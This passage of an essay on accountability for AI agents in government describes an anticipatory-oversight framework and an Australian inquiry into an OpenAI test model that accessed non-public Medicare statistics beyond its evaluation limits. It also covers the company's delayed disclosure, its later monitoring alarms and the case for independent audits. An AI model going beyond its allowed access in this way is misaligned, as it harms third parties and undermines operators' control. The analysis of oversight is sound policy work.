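*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (September 2026) accepts that nobody can usefully approve every step an agent takes, so it proposes doing most of the supervision before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, the person responsible writes an agenda that states the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a case to a person. Afterwards, she looks for patterns in what the agent did and revises the agenda.

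At the benefits office, the agent's purpose might be to pay people what they are entitled to. It would be allowed to ask an employer for payroll records but not to contact a claimant's landlord. It would have to give weight to present need, and send a claim to an official if one payment was four times the usual size. The official could find the payslip before the agency refused the woman's claim.

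If something still goes wrong, accountability depends on where the failure arose. If the agenda was careless or nobody inspected the results, the person responsible may be to blame. If the agenda was reasonable but the system didn't follow it, the provider has to answer. If everyone did their job properly, the person responsible still owes an explanation but isn't to blame.

The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that a person can answer for a harm only if she had an opportunity at the time to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that kind of harm. This reply is convincing for the head of an agency, because parliament has good reason to expect her to explain even an unforeseeable mistake.

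The account is less complete for government than for a researcher's email because, by design, it excludes agents that negotiate with one another, supervision shared by several people, and cases where an institution is in charge. A benefits agency may involve all three, with parliament, the minister and the agency each writing part of the agenda. A statute would have to settle who owns the finished agenda and who must inspect the results.

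The conditions for handing a task to a person are another weak point, because Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. A fixed trigger, such as the size of a payment, is safer than an instruction to ask for help when unsure, although it catches only problems that somebody anticipated. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* accepts that if current agents cannot meet its requirements, organisations should wait before using them for high-risk work.

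### The Medicare portal

In 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI about a step its agent had chosen. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI learnt of this in August. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a publicly available address. The company said the model had been searching for answers during an evaluation and had not accessed personal health records.

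OpenAI was not exercising authority over Australians, so this was not automated governance. But the case shows what a forum can do when an agent takes a step that its operator says it did not intend.

SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) identifies the forum as the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, whose 12 members are Labor, Liberal or independent. The actor was OpenAI, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered for it on 6 October without anyone having to decide whether the model itself could be responsible.

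Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. His reported answers explained the delay better than the breach, because they did not make clear who had set the limits of the test or why those limits had failed.

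The committee questioned a senior OpenAI executive, who conceded that the company should have contacted ministers immediately. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes the chair, Jo Briskey, calling the incident "utterly unacceptable". That was a clear public judgement by one member, but it carries less weight than a finding by the whole committee.

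As a consequence, OpenAI had to apologise publicly and face hostile headlines. At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law and whether to require companies to report such incidents. This was enough for accountability in Bovens's sense, but it fell short of a penalty.

The hearing therefore provided each of Bovens's elements to some degree, even though no person had chosen the agent's step. Its main weakness was that the committee depended on OpenAI for information, much as the Ombudsman had depended on the department during Robodebt. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known if the company had not reported it.

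OpenAI has since used machines to find such incidents faster. Kwon told the committee that an alarm now goes off if a model under test uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that this had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. OpenAI was also using its own AI models to help review about 50 petabytes of data, and it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. This supports the reply to the regress argument, because machines helped to find the incidents and people then reported and answered for them. It also suggests that OpenAI could perhaps have installed a similar alarm before June, which would leave less room for a responsibility gap.

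But OpenAI still decides what its systems search for. Anthropic, another AI company, told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. The members had little way of checking that either. A legal duty to report incidents, which OpenAI said it would support, would cover only what a company finds and recognises as an incident. An independent auditor with access to the records could look for incidents the company missed.

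The government must also explain its own delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breaches nearly two weeks after OpenAI's email and less than two weeks before the hearing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra. Although an AI agent caused the breach, officials and ministers are accountable for what they did after the email arrived.
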